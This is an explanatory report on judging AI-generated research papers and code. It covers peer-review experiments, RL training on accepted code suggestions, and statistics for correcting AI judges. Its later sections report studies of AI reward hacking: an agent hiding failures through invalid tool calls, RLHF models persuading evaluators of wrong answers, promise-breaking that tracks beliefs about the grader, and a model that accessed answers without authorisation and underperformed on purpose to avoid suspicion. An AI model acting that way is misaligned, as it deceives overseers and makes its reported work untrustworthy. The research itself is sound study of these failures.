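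## Peer review: conferences and journals as judges of AI-written papers

Epoch AI judged AI work by its own needs, whereas scientific conferences and journals use peer review, in which outside experts judge each paper. At a large machine-learning conference, several reviewers read and score a paper, and a more senior researcher weighs their reviews and recommends whether to accept it. The reviewers usually don't know who wrote the paper, so they can't favour a colleague as easily as a maintainer on GitHub can. But they mostly judge the written paper, not the code and data behind it.

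### The AI Scientist-v2 at an ICLR workshop

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several university researchers submitted three papers written by their system, The AI Scientist-v2, to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Workshops are smaller events attached to a conference, with a lower bar for preliminary work. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", focuses on negative results and received 43 submissions, including the three. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) write that the reviewers knew some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and could opt out of reviewing such papers.

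Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* lists the scores, which are out of 10:

| Subject of the paper | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A training penalty meant to help neural networks generalise | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
| Problems in detecting crop pests with deep learning | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 |
| Effect of wrong labels on a model's confidence | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

The first paper scored above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and ranked in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The team then withdrew it, as they had agreed with the organisers beforehand. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organisers skipped their own final review and could in theory have rejected the paper. The journal version, Lu, Lu and colleagues' *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026), reports that the organisers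 later said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

One acceptance out of three is a modest result, because the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% for the main ICLR conference. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance, about two would get in on average, and one or none would get in about 22% of the time.

People wrote none of the text or code, but they did a lot of selecting. The system produced about 20 research ideas, then about 20 more after the team changed the prompt to favour practical applications. The team picked three ideas, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best paper for each. Their criteria included whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors.

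Yamada and colleagues compare this filtering to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. They wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that passes review, not how often it does. Lu and colleagues add that the same papers would have existed without the filtering, along with others. But an estimate of the system's success rate would have to include those others, and the team did skilled work for the system by checking the code.

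### What the workshop's reviewers missed

The team also reviewed the three papers as if for the main conference, and would have accepted none of them. The successful paper tests whether the penalty helps a network handle arithmetic expressions it hasn't seen before. The team examined the code and found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%, so the network may have already seen many of the test expressions. They also found a result misinterpreted in a caption and a figure that contradicted the text. They still considered the paper a borderline accept for the workshop.

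Another fault, visible in the text, was that the paper didn't make clear which part of the network the penalty applied to. The team warned that readers might think it acted on the network's internal "hidden" states instead of its representation of the input. In one of the two reviews that Yamada and colleagues reprint, the reviewer makes this mistake and gives the paper a 7. The other reviewer gives it a 6, with a confidence of 2 out of 5, which on the review form means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

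### Conferences for AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, asked for papers with an AI system as first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), by the organisers Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, reports 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. Three AI reviewers scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. Human experts then read the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48, or 19% of the complete submissions.

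The AI reviewers differed widely in strictness, with GPT-5 giving an average score of 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro giving 4.23. On the 79 papers that humans also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 2.73 points, on a scale with a five-point range. It rated one paper "technically flawless" when the human reviewer suspected that the authors had reported only their positive results. No human expert reviewed the 174 papers with lower scores, so nobody knows how many good ones the AI reviewers rejected.

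Authors reported how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the paper. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of acceptances. That is roughly 59 submissions and 7 acceptances, an acceptance rate of about 12%, compared with 21% for the rest. (*The Denario project* (2025), which describes a system that wrote one of these papers, puts the number accepted at five.)

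Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better papers tended to involve more human help, but with so few papers the difference could be due to chance. Papers in which AI did more than half of the work at every stage were about as common among acceptances (55.3%) as among submissions (56.7%).

Human help was certainly needed with the references. An automated check flagged at least one possibly invented reference in 56% of the submissions.

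The International Conference on AI Scientists also received both AI-generated papers (82) and human-written ones (32) in 2025, and accepted 42 of the 114, according to *AiraXiv* (2026). Three AI reviewers assessed each paper, and a human expert made the final decision.

### Main conferences and journals

The main track of a leading conference is much harder to get into. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted 26.6% of 24,661 submissions in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

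Intology says a paper by its AI system Zochi was accepted to the 2025 main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The main conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, or about a fifth (ACL, 2025). Intology's announcement, quoted in the forum post *zochi publishes a paper*, claims that the system "independently produced a scientific discovery". It is unclear from that wording who chose the topic, edited the text and replied to the reviewers, or how many other papers Zochi had written first. Without those details, readers can't calculate a success rate from the acceptance.

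In October 2026, two AI-made papers did badly in a test at the journal *IEEE Access*, which 林 (2026), in *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題*, describes. Benjamin Skuse, a reporter for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, made both papers with the journal's agreement:

- For the first, free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini described an optics study that had never taken place. One screening tool flagged 12 invented references, and another could not verify 24.
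- For the second, a research system called FARS ran a real computational study and wrote it up. The references existed, but so many were preprints (papers that haven't been through peer review) that the editor said the journal would reject it. She also spotted meaningless labels in the figures, which the screening tools had missed.

Neither paper reached peer review. The editor knew about the test in advance and may have checked submissions more carefully than usual, so the test can't show how many such papers get through in an ordinary month.

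Developers can also use AI reviewers instead of human ones. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a system whose papers were accepted 91.9% of the time by one AI reviewer and 72.1% of the time by another. The system's papers also scored higher on average than papers accepted at two leading conferences.

Lu and colleagues tested a different AI reviewer, their own, on ICLR 2025 submissions. It matched human reviewers on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones, with both scoring 66%. But it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers in an experiment at another conference. Its balanced accuracy still matched theirs because it rejected fewer of the accepted papers. A reviewer this lenient would give an AI system a high acceptance rate even if the system's papers were mediocre.

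### How often two committees agree

Human committees are also inconsistent. The Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NeurIPS) measured this in 2014 and again in 2021 by giving about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

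| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Average acceptance rate | 26.2% | 22.7% |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Disagreement on 23% of papers sounds tolerable, but most papers are rejections that both committees agree on. The result looks worse for the accepted papers. Suppose each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers and they disagree on a share *d*. The two lists of accepted papers then have a combined length of 2*a*, and each disputed paper appears on exactly one of them. So:

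share of accepted papers that the other committee would reject = *d* / (2*a*)

For 2021 this gives 0.230 / (2 × 0.227), or 50.6%. If each committee had accepted 22.7% of the papers at random, the figure would have been 77%. Peer review is therefore much more consistent than a lottery, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had run the process again. METR's maintainers, by comparison, accepted 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged.

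Even the kappa of 0.34 slightly overstates how much the committees agreed. The 580 papers that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and Beygelzimer and colleagues count these as agreement. Excluding them lowers kappa to 0.31 but leaves the 50.6% unchanged. However, some authors put more effort into answering the committee that had given them better scores, which may have widened the gap between the committees.

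Many disagreements were about borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior reviewers what the other committee had written about papers on which the two committees disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer said the paper could have been either accepted or rejected. In another 45%, the reviewer still agreed with their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other one was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

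Stricter selection would not make the decisions more consistent. The two committees chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and agreed on only three. Choosing an AI-written paper for a special presentation would therefore be at most slightly stronger evidence than ordinary acceptance.

Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments without making decisions noticeably noisier. Submissions have since more than tripled, to 30,709 in 2026, according to *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026), so the 2021 figures may no longer hold. The reviews are also changing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that another large conference, AAAI-26, gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review, labelled as such and without a score, alongside the human reviews.

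### Whether review scores predict citations

Two committees can agree on which papers to accept and both be wrong, as in Cortes and Lawrence's example of committees that choose papers by the number of references they contain. Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 reviewers' scores with the number of citations each paper had seven years later to see whether the reviewers had been right.

For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and for these the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

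Part of this contrast may be a statistical effect. Nearly all the accepted papers had high scores, and a correlation tends to shrink when one of the two measures hardly varies. Citations are also a rough standard, since people cite papers for being useful, famous or wrong.

The best predictor of citations for accepted papers was the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (0.25). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and attracts readers. If so, AI-written papers could have an advantage that has little to do with their science, because language models write fluently even about weak results.

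One acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a paper is good, and weaker evidence that the system behind it can do good research. A large batch of unselected papers would be much stronger evidence. If a system submitted 100 papers to a conference like NeurIPS and got 23 accepted, its acceptance rate would match the conference average, give or take about eight percentage points. But volunteers would have to write 300 reviews, at three per paper. Sakana AI submitted only three papers partly to avoid overburdening reviewers.

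### How repeated submission produces an acceptance

When decisions are this noisy, persistence pays. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other. If a paper has a chance *p* each time and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses invented values of *p*:

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
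|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 15% | 15% | 39% | 56% | 80% | 96% |
| 25% | 25% | 58% | 76% | 94% | >99% |

Repeated submissions of the same paper aren't fully independent, because every committee will object to an obvious flaw, but authors can fix flaws between submissions. Human researchers often resubmit, and Cortes and Lawrence found that at least 427 of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared elsewhere. Resubmission helps good papers as well as bad ones.

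An AI system can also submit many papers at once. As the table shows, if each of 20 papers has a 5% chance of acceptance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be accepted. A company could then truthfully announce that a leading conference had accepted its system's paper, and readers could not know about the other 19.

Mass submission can also lower the standard for acceptance. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 human-written papers and accepts the best quarter. If 10,000 poor AI-written papers then arrive and the conference still accepts a quarter, it will take 5,000 papers, nearly all from the original group. A typical human-written paper's chance of acceptance rises from 25% to about 50%. Some venues have started to limit submissions. The preprint server arXiv introduced monthly caps per author in 2026, after a surge of low-quality automated papers.

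### Rules about who wrote the paper

Almost all journals and conferences refuse to list an AI as an author, according to Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025). The conference's organisers argue that this policy encourages researchers to hide how much AI contributed.

A ban on AI authors doesn't necessarily ban AI-written text. *IEEE Access*, for example, allows it if the human authors name the system in the acknowledgements and state which sections it wrote and how much it contributed. But the journal relies on authors to disclose this honestly. FARS had put a disclosure in the second test paper, but Skuse deleted it and submitted the paper under his own name.

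The main argument for requiring a human author is that somebody has to answer for the work. In August 2026, Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, checked whether authors could answer for theirs, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026). He picked ten papers that were due for rejection without review and asked to talk to their authors. He was able to do so for seven papers. For three papers, the authors couldn't answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract. The journal rejected all ten.

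Such an interview tests whether authors understand their paper, which is more useful to know than whether an AI wrote it. De Icaza would similarly rather ask code contributors whether they understand their own fix. An author who can explain and defend an AI-written paper would pass. The interview doesn't prove that an AI wrote the paper, and these ten papers were already among the weakest submissions. Interviews also take time, and a conference with 30,000 submissions couldn't interview every author.

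Rules against AI-written work distort the record of AI success in peer review, as they do when maintainers close pull requests for looking AI-written. ICLR had agreed to reject Sakana AI's three papers automatically after review, whatever their scores. A list of final decisions would therefore show three failures, including the paper that reviewers wanted to accept. Conversely, an accepted paper counts as a human success if its authors conceal that AI wrote it.

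Venues that invite AI-led work avoid both problems, because authors have less reason to hide AI's role and a good paper can remain accepted. One workshop at NeurIPS (2026) has a separate track for such papers and a public trial of AI peer review.

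## Accepted code suggestions, and what happens when models are trained on them

Peer review takes months to produce one decision per paper, while a programmer using an AI code editor accepts or rejects suggestions all day. The editor shows a suggested continuation of the code, and the programmer presses Tab to keep it or carries on typing. These decisions come from real work and take almost no effort to collect, and companies use them to both measure and train their models. Training changes what an acceptance is evidence of, because it rewards the model for whatever gets a suggestion accepted, whether or not the code is good.

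### What the editor logs

Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, list the events that GitHub Copilot recorded for 2,047 users over four weeks in early 2022:

| Event | Average per user | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Moment when a suggestion might be appropriate | 13,085 | |
| Suggestion shown | 1,872 | 14% of these moments |
| Suggestion accepted | 504 | 27% of those shown |
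| Still unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 | 65% of those accepted |
| Still unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 | 48% of those accepted |
| Less than about a third edited after 10 minutes | 382 | 76% of those accepted |

Programmers changed or deleted about half of the accepted suggestions within ten minutes, so pressing Tab is a much weaker commitment than merging a pull request. Sometimes they press it only because a suggestion looks worth trying.

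Dismissals are harder to interpret, since programmers rarely reject a suggestion explicitly. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this kind of training, in which the system logs a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who reads a suggestion, learns something from it and types a better version therefore counts as rejecting it.

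### Accepting suggestions and feeling productive

GitHub also asked these users how much they agreed with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot." Of all the usage measures, acceptance rate correlated most strongly with the average answer, but the correlation was weak (0.24), accounting for about 6% of the variation between users. The share of accepted suggestions that were still unchanged after ten minutes did not correlate with the answers.

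Ziegler and colleagues at GitHub suggest that a rough draft can help a programmer more than a perfect but obvious line. Alternatively, people who like the tool may both accept more suggestions and rate it more highly. The study can't separate these explanations, and it measured only perceived productivity.

Developers can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed.

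The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's generations, excluding three developers whose data METR couldn't collect. This rate doesn't measure the work of reviewing and fixing AI output, or the time spent on failed attempts. All of the developers said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding everything.

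Becker and colleagues didn't test whether developers who accepted more suggestions worked faster, so acceptance could still track real productivity to some degree. But a correlation between acceptance and how productive developers feel is poor evidence that it does.

The 19% is also out of date. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). An additional 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR believes the true speed-up was larger, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. It called the data unreliable and is redesigning the study.

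Self-reports remain much more optimistic. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median estimate among 349 technical workers was that AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff, who know the earlier trial best, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

### How Cursor trains on accepts and rejects

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trains its completion model, Tab, on users' decisions. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. In their simplified example, the rewards are:

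- 0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance scores 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance scores -0.15. The model therefore scores highest by making a suggestion only when *p*, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. Staying silent scores zero, which lets the model avoid the penalty for a rejected suggestion. Without that penalty, making a suggestion would never score worse than staying silent.

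The calculation holds only for data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions to users. Each round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates its release to September 12, 2025. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would show 790 for the same number of requests, and users would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to about 487.

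Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions, but the 28% alone doesn't show that the model became much better at writing code. Most of the change could come from withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected. Cursor's article doesn't report whether programmers finished their work sooner.

### Raising the rate with easy suggestions

A model can also raise its acceptance rate by avoiding the suggestions that would help most. In this invented example, it has 100 chances to finish an obvious line and 100 chances to write a whole function:

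| | Obvious line | Whole function |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 60% | 20% |
| Time saved if accepted | 2 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Time lost if rejected | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Net time saved over 100 suggestions | 40 seconds | 1,040 seconds |

A model that offers both the obvious lines and less obvious code has an acceptance rate of 40% and saves the programmer 18 minutes. If it offers only the obvious lines, its acceptance rate rises to 60%, but it saves only 40 seconds.

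Cursor's simplified reward would push the model towards this worse behaviour. Each function has a 20% chance of acceptance, below the 25% threshold, so the model would learn not to offer it. The right threshold depends on what is at stake:

threshold = time lost if rejected / (time lost if rejected + time saved if accepted)

This gives 2/62, or about 3%, for the functions and 2/4, or 50%, for the obvious lines. Cursor says its real reward accounts for the size of a suggestion, which should reduce the problem, but it doesn't give the formula.

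Ziegler and colleagues warned of an even simpler trick, cutting each suggestion in half and showing the second half only after the user accepts the first. If users accept 30 of 100 whole suggestions, they might accept 60 of 130 halves, which raises the rate from 30% to 46% even though they accept the same code.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub then began to optimise for other measures as well, including the number of characters that users accept and keep. An early version of the new training produced completions that were too long and padded with comments.

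### Training an agent on users' reactions

Cursor has since applied a similar method to Composer, its coding agent, which carries out whole requests. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version every five hours, based on how users respond. In a comparison with live users, the trained version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

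Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures didn't count. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures and the second by changing the reward.

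Jackson and colleagues argue that live users are harder to cheat than a simulated test, because they are trying to get something done and will notice if it doesn't work. This is a good argument for failures that show up at once, but a weaker one for hidden bugs, because the code may look like a success to the user for months. Follow-up fixes would expose some of these bugs, but weeks too late for a model that changes every five hours.

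### When approval rewards wrong answers

Rewarding approval becomes more dangerous when people can't easily tell whether the work is right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually, a second model learns to predict people's ratings, and the main model then trains to get high predicted ratings.

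The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. For the questions, they used two versions of the rating model, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbots. They asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests.

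Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. People accepted far more of the wrong ones:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, yet they often passed all the evaluators' tests. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier programs and still made more mistakes.

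A rise in false acceptances can look like progress. Suppose that, both before and after training, 35% of programs are correct and people accept 80% of the correct ones. With the error rates in the table, overall approval would rise from 47% to 59% even though the share of correct programs stayed the same.

There are serious doubts about how far the result generalises. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The rating model never saw the passage. Training therefore couldn't reward correct answers, and the model could improve at little except persuasion.

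Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the conflict between reward and accuracy disappeared. When they cut the passages short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the programming experiment, where about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

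The original study is still good evidence that people in a hurry accept more wrong answers once training has made those answers persuasive. It doesn't show how often ordinary training, with enough information to reward correct answers, has this effect.

### Models that follow the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training teaches a model to seek reward, which it defines as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards good work, a model aiming to please the grader behaves identically to one aiming to do the job.

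The researchers tested whether the model follows the grader's preferences or those of OpenAI's leadership by changing what it believed about them. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and the leadership prefers another, and a second copy on documents that reversed the preferences. The difference in how often the two copies use a style shows whose preference they follow. With only one copy, the researchers could not have ruled out that the model adopted a style because the documents mentioned it often.

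They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that had no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
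|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on its prediction of what would earn a good grade. An evaluator who looked only at the last column would have missed this and judged the late version more honest.

These were unfinished versions of an older model, and the trend was clearer on some tasks than others. The finding matters for acceptance decisions because a person who decides whether to accept a model's work is also grading it. If a model behaves well only where it expects a check, its acceptance rate is weak evidence about work that nobody will check.

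### Automated checks can be gamed too

Automated checks are no safer a target, because a model can skip a difficult test, write code that handles only the tested cases, or look up the answer, as models did on SWE-Bench Pro. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

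This kind of cheating can spread to other behaviour. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. Højmark and colleagues found that, on one coding-style measure, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for this version and 33 for the original.

Each target leaves a different way to score well without doing the work well:

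| What training rewards | What can raise the reward without better work |
|---|---|
| Acceptance of each suggestion | Offering only easy suggestions, or splitting them up |
| Characters accepted and kept | Padding the code |
| Users' reactions to an agent | Avoiding risky work, or failing in ways the log omits |
| Approval after a short review | Persuasive errors and code that is hard to check |
| Passing automated tests | Skipping tests, covering only tested cases, finding the answers |

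A person who reads the code will often spot a skipped test, and a developer can then close the loophole, much as Cognition's task authors try to cheat their own rubrics before using them. Persuasive errors are harder to find because the reviewers who would have to report them believe the code is correct. But a user will complain about a program that passes every test and doesn't do what they asked.

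A judge's ability to detect errors may matter more than whether the judge is human. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the training reward came from automated tests rather than people. The researchers used only the two easiest tests for each problem, to imitate a hurried reviewer. Models trained on this weak check wrote programs that also fooled the human evaluators. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct outputs, and their wrong ones misled people far less often.

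## What human judgment costs and how to combine it with automated scores

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, trained models misled reviewers who were working under tight time limits. Longer reviews should catch more errors, but reviewers' time is already the main expense in most studies of acceptance. Researchers can save much of that time by having people judge a sample of the work and using their verdicts to correct an automated score for the rest.

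### Hours of human work per model

The totals in this table come from multiplying published averages, so they are approximate.

| Study | Human work before testing any model | Human work for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Collecting and cleaning 240 past projects | 91 to 137 hours |
| GDPval (220 tasks) | Writing the tasks, then about five reviews of each | At least 1,980 hours |
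| METR, March 2026 | Recruiting four maintainers, who also reviewed 47 human patches | 30 to 63 reviews of patches that passed the tests |
| FrontierCode (first version) | At least 6,000 hours | Almost none |
| Merge records on GitHub | None | None for the researcher |

The 137 hours for the Remote Labor Index is based on three 11.4-minute judgments per project. The third is unnecessary when the first two agree, so the minimum is 91 hours. The human versions were cheap because clients had already paid for most of them. Mazeika and colleagues bought 550 samples of past work for about $22,500 and built most of the benchmark from them.

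GDPval's figure covers 1,980 comparisons that took over an hour each. GDPval values an expert's 109-minute first review at $86, based on median wages. At that rate, 1,980 hours cost about $94,000, and GDPval's highly experienced graders probably earn more than the median. Ranking several models' work in one sitting would reduce the cost per model.

Remote Labor Index projects are larger than GDPval tasks, but judging one takes about a fifth as long as a GDPval comparison, partly because evaluators can stop at the first disqualifying flaw. Mazeika and colleagues expect judgments to take longer as the work improves. If each judgment took an hour, a full run with three evaluators would take 720 hours.

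Lu and colleagues' maintainers spent at least 6,000 hours writing FrontierCode's 150 tasks. That would be enough time to judge about 44 models on the Remote Labor Index, or three on GDPval. The time is well spent only if the tasks stay useful, and Cognition introduced a harder version less than five months after the first.

In the March study, METR (2026) had maintainers record how long each review took, but it published neither the times nor the hourly pay. As a rough guide, METR paid developers $150 an hour in one of its developer productivity trials and $50 in the next. At those rates, the March study's 343 reviews would have cost between $8,600 and $25,700 if each took half an hour. METR believes the lower rate affected which developers took part, so a study that pays maintainers too little could also get an unrepresentative group.

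### Delay and the burden on maintainers

METR's March study appeared more than five months after the newest model it tested was released. Adding later models to a study also gets harder with time. *EuroExec* (2026), which has experts evaluate AI on executive decisions, warns that an organisation eventually loses access to its original experts and that a new group would produce different numbers. Researchers can partly correct for this difference by giving each new group some work that the previous group has already judged. If the new group accepts more of that work, its standard is looser, and researchers can adjust for that.

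Using merge records requires no new reviewing, because maintainers have already done it. Submitting AI patches to live projects as an experiment would take up the time of maintainers who never agreed to take part. In METR's study, maintainers accepted fewer than 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, so most such reviews would give a project nothing it could use. METR avoided imposing on maintainers by paying them and working in private copies of the projects. Sakana AI had the workshop organisers' agreement, and reviewers could opt out. But reviewers who know about a study may read more carefully than usual.

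### Correcting many automated scores with a few human ones

An AI judge can score thousands of items cheaply, but its acceptance rate may be far from the human one. On the Remote Labor Index, the AI judge accepted 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's work and human evaluators accepted 8.33%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to correct such a judge. The judge scores every item, people judge a random sample of the same kind of items, and the researcher adds the average difference between them:

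estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample

A verdict counts as 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The estimate is right on average no matter how inaccurate the judge is, because the sample measures the judge's error directly. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen formula, this method doesn't need separate figures for the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

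An estimate can be right on average and still be imprecise. Suppose the Remote Labor Index had thousands of projects and the same two acceptance rates, 18.8% for the judge and 8.33% for people. In a random sample of 100 projects, the judge might accept 22 and people 10. The human verdicts alone would give an estimate of 10%. The correction would give 18.8% + (10% − 22%) = 6.8%, which is almost as far below the true rate as the human-only estimate is above it.

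The correction was too large. The judge's acceptance rate was 3.2 points higher in the sample than in the full set, so the formula lowered the human acceptance rate by the same amount. But people accept fewer than half of the projects that the judge accepts, so the adjustment should have been less than half as large.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the judge a weight, *w*:

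estimate = human average on the sample + *w* × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. When the judge has scored far more items than people have, the best weight is:

*w* = covariance of human and judge verdicts / variance of judge verdicts

If the judge accepts everything that people accept, this simplifies to the human acceptance rate divided by the judge's, or 8.33 / 18.8 = 0.44. Each acceptance by the judge then counts as 0.44 of a human acceptance. In the example, the estimate becomes 10% + 0.44 × (18.8% − 22%) = 8.6%.

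### Why the plain correction is worse than no judge

The variance per human-judged item shows how much each method's estimate depends on which items happen to be sampled. Dividing it by the number of human-judged items and taking the square root gives the standard error. The table's figures are for an automated judge that accepts everything people accept and has scored very many items.

| Method | Variance per human-judged item | Items needed for a standard error of 2 points |
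|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 0.076 | About 190 |
| Plain correction | 0.094 | About 235 |
| Judge weighted at 0.44 | 0.046 | About 115 |

A yes-or-no event with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which increases with *p* up to 50%. When only human judgments are used, the event is a human acceptance, which has a probability of 8.33%. The plain correction has to measure how often the judge accepts something people reject, which happens for 10.5% of items. Because these mistakes are more common than human acceptances, their rate is harder to measure precisely.

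With the weight, only the 18.8% of items that the judge accepts are still uncertain. People accept 44% of those, so the variance is 0.188 × 0.44 × 0.56, or 0.046.

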